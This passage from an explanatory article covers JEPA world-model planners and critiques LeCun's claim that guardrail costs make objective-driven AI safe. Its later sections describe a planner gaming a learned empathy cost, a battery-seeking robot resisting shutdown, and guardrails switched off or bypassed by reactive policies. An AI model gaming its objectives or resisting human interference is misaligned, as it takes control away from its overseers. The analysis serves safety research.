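*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), FAIR's successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, drops the sub-goal pictures. Its predictors have 22 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot. The encoder, now V-JEPA 2.1, stayed frozen. On a real Franka arm, given one picture of the final state, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. Its pick-and-place rate is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% and 80%. The trials differ too much for a direct comparison, but the drop suggests that V-JEPA 2-AC's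 success depended heavily on the sub-goal pictures.

π0.5, a model that takes instructions in words and outputs actions directly, did better on pick-and-place (53%) but grasped an object in only 5% of trials and never lifted one. Zholus and colleagues suspect that its training data rarely included words like "lift".

They also found that longer plans require training on longer chains of predictions. When predictors were trained on chains of two, larger models were often no better at reaching around an obstacle in simulation. After training on chains of ten, performance rose steadily with computation, though models below 300 million parameters still got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. Pushing an object towards a target was harder, and no model managed it with fewer than about $10^{22}$ training operations.

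Prediction error followed a smooth curve as model size increased. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within 0.0006 on real robot data. However, according to the curve, the largest models are close to the lowest error they can reach with the current data and method.

### LeJEPA and SIGReg

A frozen encoder cannot adapt to represent the information a robot needs. Training the encoder together with the predictor solves this but reintroduces the risk of collapse. I-JEPA and V-JEPA used a target encoder and a stop-gradient to prevent collapse. *LeJEPA*, which Balestriero and LeCun released in November 2025, replaces both with an explicit penalty on collapse, like those in Barlow Twins and VICReg.

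The penalty, SIGReg, pushes the outputs towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Testing this directly is hard when each output has hundreds of numbers, so SIGReg tests one direction at a time. It picks a random direction $u_m$, reduces each output in the batch $Z$ to its position along that direction, and computes a statistic $T$ that measures how far these positions are from a standard bell curve. It then averages over $M$ directions:

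$$\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T(Z u_m)$$

A distribution that is Gaussian along every direction is itself Gaussian, by a known theorem. SIGReg therefore detects cases that VICReg misses, such as the earlier example of a square with a thousand images on each corner. Along one side of the square, the outputs take only two values, so their distribution is far from a bell curve.

Balestriero and LeCun also justify aiming for a Gaussian distribution by proving that it minimises the bias of certain simple prediction methods when the later task is unknown and the total spread is fixed. LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet under frozen evaluation, about the same as I-JEPA, with a single weight to tune. Its loss also tracks classification accuracy closely, unlike V-JEPA's.

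Das and Chaudhari (2026) have since challenged the Gaussian target. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, they show that SIGReg doesn't reach this target in practice and argue that it shouldn't, because the target conflicts with the part of the loss that makes related outputs similar. With a looser penalty, they matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. SIGReg clearly protects against collapse, but its success may not depend on the outputs being Gaussian.

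### LeWorldModel and LeWAM

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used SIGReg to train an encoder and an action-conditioned predictor together, directly from pixels. The loss has two terms:

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

PLDM, the closest earlier method to LeWorldModel, needed seven loss terms, derived from VICReg, and was harder to train. LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It represents each frame with 192 numbers, so it can produce a complete plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a planner built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder.

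All of LeWorldModel's tests took place in simulation. The main one is Push-T, in which the planner must push a T-shaped block into a target position. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, later ran LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM under identical conditions. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, DINO-WM led with 86%, against 72% for LeWorldModel and 62% for PLDM. LeWorldModel did worst on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Its developers suspect that a world with so few variables cannot easily fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian.

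*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) adds a policy, a network that proposes actions directly, trained together with the encoder and predictor on recorded actions. The planner starts from the policy's proposals rather than random candidates and adjusts them to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, the success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with distant goals.

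Better prediction explains only part of these large gains. On four of the tasks, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average without any planning. The gains were also measured in simulation, and LeWAM's planner has not yet been tested on a physical robot. In their physical robot trials, Fu and colleagues ran only the policy, which succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 26 for π0.5.

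### When planning in a learned space is exact

All these planners measure distance between representations and hope that it corresponds to distance in the world. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved when this is true. They describe the world by $N$ latent variables $z$, such as positions and angles, which a camera turns into an image. The encoder turns the image into a representation $h(z)$. The latent variables are independent and Gaussian, and change from one moment to the next by

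$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two moments are. Training makes $h(z)$ and $h(z')$ as close as possible while keeping $h(z)$ Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z) \rVert^2 \;\geq\; 2(1-\rho)N$$

and that the two sides are equal only if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The best possible encoder therefore recovers every latent variable, up to a rotation of the whole set.

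This is because nonlinear functions of $z$ are harder to predict than linear ones. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 between the two moments, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion of the latent variables therefore raises the loss.

A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so $\lVert Qz - Qz_g \rVert = \lVert z - z_g \rVert$. If the cost function also stays the same under rotation, the best plan in the learned space is also the best plan in the real one. This result concerns only the encoder and assumes the model predicts the effects of actions correctly.

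LeWorldModel's squared distance satisfies the condition on the cost, but V-JEPA 2-AC's sum of absolute differences does not. Measured that way, the distance from the origin to the point (1, 1) changes from 2 to 1.41 when the point is rotated by 45 degrees about the origin. A rule about one variable, such as keeping a knife still, also fails the condition, because after an unknown rotation each number in the representation can mix the knife's position with other variables. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) prove that a further step can separate the variables if each one affects a different set of observed quantities. This separation matters for guardrails, which would often have to refer to particular objects.

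Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent variables, stable statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. With any other distribution, the most predictable feature is a nonlinear function of a latent variable, so training favours that function over the variable itself.

In their experiments with a simulated two-joint arm, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the representation when they sampled the angles from a Gaussian, but never more than 50% when the angles came from the movements of an arm pursuing goals. Those movements also broke other assumptions of the theorem. A separate result bounds the error when training is slightly imperfect, but the bound is loose for consecutive video frames. At $\rho = 0.999$, it multiplies any shortfall in the loss by about 500.

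The theorem also supports SIGReg specifically less than the paper's title suggests. The proof requires only uncorrelated outputs with equal variance, which VICReg also encourages, and the two methods recovered latent variables equally well in simulations with up to 2,048 Gaussian variables. SIGReg did better when the latent variables had more extreme values than a Gaussian.

A Gaussian target also suits angles poorly, because angles wrap around in a circle. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues extended the theory to curved spaces in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (September 2026). They prove that if the latent variables are spread evenly over a sphere, an encoder with the same spherical target also recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. The Gaussian is therefore unique only in flat space. In their experiments, a target of the wrong shape distorted the representation, so a designer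 may need to know the shape of the latent space in advance.

### Small changes and stalled plans

A planner with a good representation can still fail when the scene looks unfamiliar. In May 2026, Maes and colleagues, whose team includes LeCun and Balestriero, used their *stable-worldmodel* benchmark to change one visual feature of Push-T at a time. The following are success rates:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
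|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The starting scores are far below the 94%, 78% and 92% of the standard test, so this version was evidently much harder. A new background colour still cut LeWorldModel's success rate by almost nine tenths, although it has no effect on how the block moves. Changing the pusher's colour lowered DINO-WM's score only slightly, but that score was already low. These small models were trained on a narrow set of scenes, so the result may not carry over to RoboJEPA, which was trained on far more varied data.

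Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error was a weak indicator of which individual plans would fail. Zholus and colleagues found that models with lower prediction error planned better. These findings are compatible because the first comes from comparing attempts by the same model and the second from comparing different models.

Some of the remaining failures come from the search. *Stuck in Place* (2026) reports that JEPA planners on pushing tasks fail mainly by stalling. A planner that refines its previous plan step by step can end up with nearly the same plan again. The arm then barely moves, the next image looks the same, and the cycle repeats. More accurate predictions alone don't fix this. In other cases, the encoder had discarded a variable that the task needed, which a better search can't fix.

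According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a world model of this kind can guide a robot only when the goal is close to the end of the trajectory it predicts. Longer tasks still require intermediate goals from outside the model, which people supplied for V-JEPA 2-AC.

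## Objective-driven AI and its safety claims

Planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC cover only part of a larger design for autonomous machines. LeCun set out this design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), before FAIR published I-JEPA. He later called the approach objective-driven AI, and it is the basis of his claim that engineers can make such machines safe by construction.

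### The 2022 design

The cost module has two parts, a fixed intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The table lists them separately and shows how much of the design V-JEPA 2-AC implements.

| Part | Role in LeCun's design | Counterpart in V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from proposed actions | Action-conditioned predictor |
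| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost | Search over random candidates |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | No separate module |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores states with a fixed function | None; the only cost is the distance to the goal picture |
| Critic | Learns to predict future intrinsic cost | None |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other parts to the task and sets sub-goals | People, who supplied the goal pictures |

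A decision runs much as in V-JEPA 2-AC, except that the cost module takes the place of the distance to the goal picture. The cost of a state $s$ is a weighted sum:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The terms $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost. For a robot they might penalise overheating, excessive force or a low battery, and LeCun also suggests terms for curiosity and for the company of people. He writes that the intrinsic cost terms must never change through learning or outside interference, or the machine's behaviour could drift. The terms $TC_j$ belong to the critic. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so the machine can pursue different sub-goals at different times.

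The critic estimates consequences beyond the steps the world model simulates. It retrieves an old state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost a time $\delta$ later from memory, and learns to predict that cost from the state by reducing $\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$. A robot could learn this way that walking far from its charger leads to an empty battery an hour later.

Planning every movement is slow, so the design also has a reactive mode, in which a policy network chooses an action directly from the current state without using the world model or the cost. The machine can train this network to copy the planner's decisions, much as a person practises a skill until it becomes automatic.

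### The safety claim

At Harvard two years later, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gave safety a larger place in the design. He separated the task cost $T$, which measures the distance to the goal, from guardrail costs $G$, which are fixed and apply to every predicted state along the way. For a plan of $N$ steps, the machine chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\left[\,T(s_N) + \sum_{t=1}^{N} G(s_t)\right]$$

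The argument for safety is that the planner must compute the guardrail cost of every plan it considers before choosing an action, even in situations that nobody foresaw. Users can change the task but not the guardrails, so a clever request cannot override them. Engineers can also read and test a guardrail separately from the rest of the system.

Fine-tuning a language model offers nothing comparable. It makes harmful answers less likely, but it relies on examples, and people will always write prompts unlike any of them. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss this "long tail" of prompts as a cause of nonsense answers, and the same reasoning applies to harmful ones.

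In 2025 LeCun described what the guardrails might contain, in response to fellow neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had argued that people cannot keep smarter machines subservient and should give them something like a mother's instinct to care. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. His two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy. He added many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared them to the instincts that evolved in animals.

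LeCun doesn't expect anyone to get these rules right on the first attempt. In the 2024 lecture he proposed trial and error in sandboxes (closed test environments) and compared writing objectives to making laws. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. This is a sensible way to improve a machine, but it supports a weaker claim than safety by construction, because engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes.

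### The case against language models

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a short calculation from the same lecture. A language model outputs an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

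With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 500$, this is 0.7%. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula assumes that the risk of error is the same at every token and that the model never corrects a mistake. In real answers, many tokens are almost certain given the others. If only 20 of the 500 involve a real choice, each with a 1% risk of error, the answer is correct 82% of the time. A model can also correct a mistake later in the answer. Even with a 1% risk at all 500 tokens, repairing 90% of the errors would cut the effective error rate to 0.1% and raise the chance of a correct answer to 61%. If a program can recognise a correct answer, even a success rate of 0.7% is enough, since 1,000 independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time.

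Errors compound when JEPA planners chain predictions, just as they do when language models generate text. V-JEPA 2-AC limits this by using a new camera image after every action. If correction can keep a planner's errors from compounding, it can also do this for a language model.

In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun accepts that some systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, and that computers can check programs and proofs. He no longer counts such systems as pure language models. He calls their search "very primitive" because it works on sequences of tokens, and he thinks a machine should search in an abstract representation space instead.

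The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the stronger version of LeCun's case. In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. LeCun could reply that such a system is more than a pure language model, but his argument would then no longer apply to the most important systems.

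LeCun's claims about vision are better supported. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the training text of a large language model. Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment before. But tests do show that models are weak at vision. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, and found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text.

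Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so the remaining weakness on questions of this kind is small. JEPAs have also not been shown to avoid this weakness. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 scored far closer to chance than to human performance.

These results concern what language models can do, and a model that proves theorems may still be hard to control. None of them refutes LeCun's point that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a model's behavior on unfamiliar prompts. It is not yet known whether guardrails do better in unfamiliar situations.

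### Writing a cost for harm

A guardrail has to be a function that takes a state of the world and returns a number. This is easy for an overheating motor, since the function can use a temperature reading. Nobody knows how to write such a function for empathy. LeCun suggests a cost function whose value falls when the robot perceives joy in people nearby, but doesn't explain how to compute it.

Alignment researchers have objected that this leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. The obvious way to build the cost function is to train a network on labelled scenes of happy and unhappy people, then freeze it. That network will make mistakes on unfamiliar scenes, just as a fine-tuned language model does on unfamiliar prompts. Freezing it prevents drift but also preserves those mistakes. The planner makes the problem worse because it searches for whatever gets the lowest cost. If a screen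 full of smiling faces scores better than a contented person, a capable planner may discover this.

Some of the other suggested drives could work against human control. A robot that plans to avoid a low battery has a reason to stop people from cutting its power. LeCun answers fears of a takeover by arguing that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people will design the machines' goals. But the robot could resist without any desire to dominate, as long as its planner predicts a higher cost if people interfere. Submission to humans would be the natural guardrail, but someone would first have to define which humans the machine should obey, what counts as an instruction, and what to do when two people disagree.

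A guardrail also has to refer to things in the world model. A reader of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that something as complex as a human is hard to pick out in a learned model whose contents may shift. If the encoder keeps learning, a number that once indicated a person nearby may come to mean something else, while the guardrail that uses it stays the same. Freezing the encoder avoids this but prevents the machine from learning to represent new kinds of hazard. Even under the ideal conditions of Klindt and colleagues' theorem, a rule about one object needs a further step to find that object in the representation.

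The LessWrong analysis also identifies a real advantage of the design. Because the machine plans explicitly, people could inspect the states it predicts and reject a catastrophic plan before it is carried out. A language model that acts directly provides no such predictions to inspect. Because a JEPA doesn't output images, people would need a way to read its representations. FAIR has trained separate networks that turn V-JEPA's predictions back into images, which helps, but these images cannot reliably show what the representations left out.

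### The configurator

According to the same analysis, the configurator is critical for safety because it is the only way people can change the machine's motives. It is also the module LeCun specified least. He called it the "most mysterious" and left open how it could learn to break a task into sub-goals.

In the cost formula, each fixed term $IC_i$ has a weight $u_i$, so a configurator can switch the term off without altering it by setting the weight to zero. LeCun warned that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives, including guardrails, hard to control, and he preferred to let the configurator change only the weights. It would be safer to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrails' weights as well.

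Fixing a guardrail's weight would still leave a gap, because the configurator also tunes perception to extract the information that matters for the task. If a robot is carrying a pan across the kitchen, perception might drop a child's toy on the floor as irrelevant. The guardrail then couldn't take the toy into account, and the robot could step on it.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, wants to avoid these problems by building AI without goals. His proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but would not choose actions to bring about a result. It could also estimate the chance that another system's action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. LeCun wants machines to have goals, because planning towards a goal makes them useful, and relies on guardrails to keep the plans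 safe. Bengio's approach removes the incentive to get around a guardrail, at least in the system that estimates harm, but both approaches need a model that predicts harm correctly.

### How a harmful plan passes a guardrail

Suppose a planner has two plans, and a guardrail that forbids any plan with a predicted hazard above 0.1.

| | Task cost | Predicted hazard | True hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
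| Plan B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both plans pass the guardrail, and the planner picks A because its task cost is lower. The guardrail worked as designed, but it constrains only the predicted hazard, which matches the true hazard only if the world model is accurate.

With an accurate prediction of 0.9, the limit would exclude plan A. A guardrail that is only a cost term, as in the 2024 formula, might not. If the hazard has a weight of 0.3, plan A has a total cost of $0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.47$ and plan B has a cost of 0.5, so the planner chooses plan A despite predicting the hazard. Any weight above one third would reverse this choice, but a more attractive task would require a higher weight. A guardrail meant to be absolute should therefore be a hard limit.

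LeCun's kitchen knife shows how differently a guardrail can fail:

- The rule may be badly written. If it restricts only how fast the arm moves, the robot can still hand someone the knife blade first.
- The prediction may be wrong. The model predicts that a person will stand still, and the person steps forward.
- The representation may omit the hazard. If the encoder gives a knife and a spoon the same output, neither a perfect rule nor a perfect predictor can help.

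More testing of the rule would not fix the other two failures, which need their own repairs. Experiments on JEPA planners have already shown harmless versions of both. Changing the background colour made most of LeWorldModel's plans fail, and some encoders had discarded a variable that the task needed. A JEPA can leave out unpredictable details, which helps with leaves on a tree, but it might also leave out a toddler's next step, which is hard to predict too.

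Search makes wrong predictions more dangerous than their average frequency suggests. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 8,000 candidates per decision. If a similar planner had a hazard limit and its model wrongly cleared one candidate in a thousand, about eight harmful candidates would pass at each decision. If harmful shortcuts also tended to reach the goal faster, the planner would often choose one of the eight.

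LeCun's partial answer is to have the model predict a range of possible outcomes and plan for the worst. If the range for plan A ran from 0.05 to 0.9, the limit would exclude it. This works only if the predicted range reflects the model's uncertainty. LeCun's list of unsolved problems in the same lecture included planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain.

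V-JEPA 2-AC does not test any of these ideas. It makes a single prediction for each candidate, and its cost has no term for harm. It does limit the size of each movement, because predictions would be less reliable for larger movements, which would be unlike those in its training data. This limit does more for accuracy than for safety, since a small movement can still knock over a glass. The trials on the two Franka arms therefore provide evidence about planning but not about guardrails.

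The reactive mode raises a further difficulty, because a policy network that acts directly never computes the guardrail cost. It may have learned safe behavior from the planner's examples, but LeCun criticizes fine-tuning for the same reliance on examples. The difficulty is a practical one, since LeWAM ran only the policy on its physical robot. To keep the guarantee, a machine would have to check even its reactive actions against the guardrails, which would make them slower.

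### LeCun's move to AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up named after "advanced machine intelligence", his preferred term for the kind of intelligence found in animals and people. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. At a conference that July, LeCun said he had left Meta to build world models and called large language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

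AMI Labs has kept its product plans private. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models and one of the researchers behind V-JEPA, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). It has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Guardrails for doctors' software would have to address harms that a robot arm's camera never records, such as a drug interaction that appears weeks later.

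LeCun's public statements on safety have been about the risk as a whole. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In the same interview, according to Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes. A better sandbox would contain a language model as well as an objective-driven machine, so this explanation supports containment but does not particularly support guardrails inside the planner.
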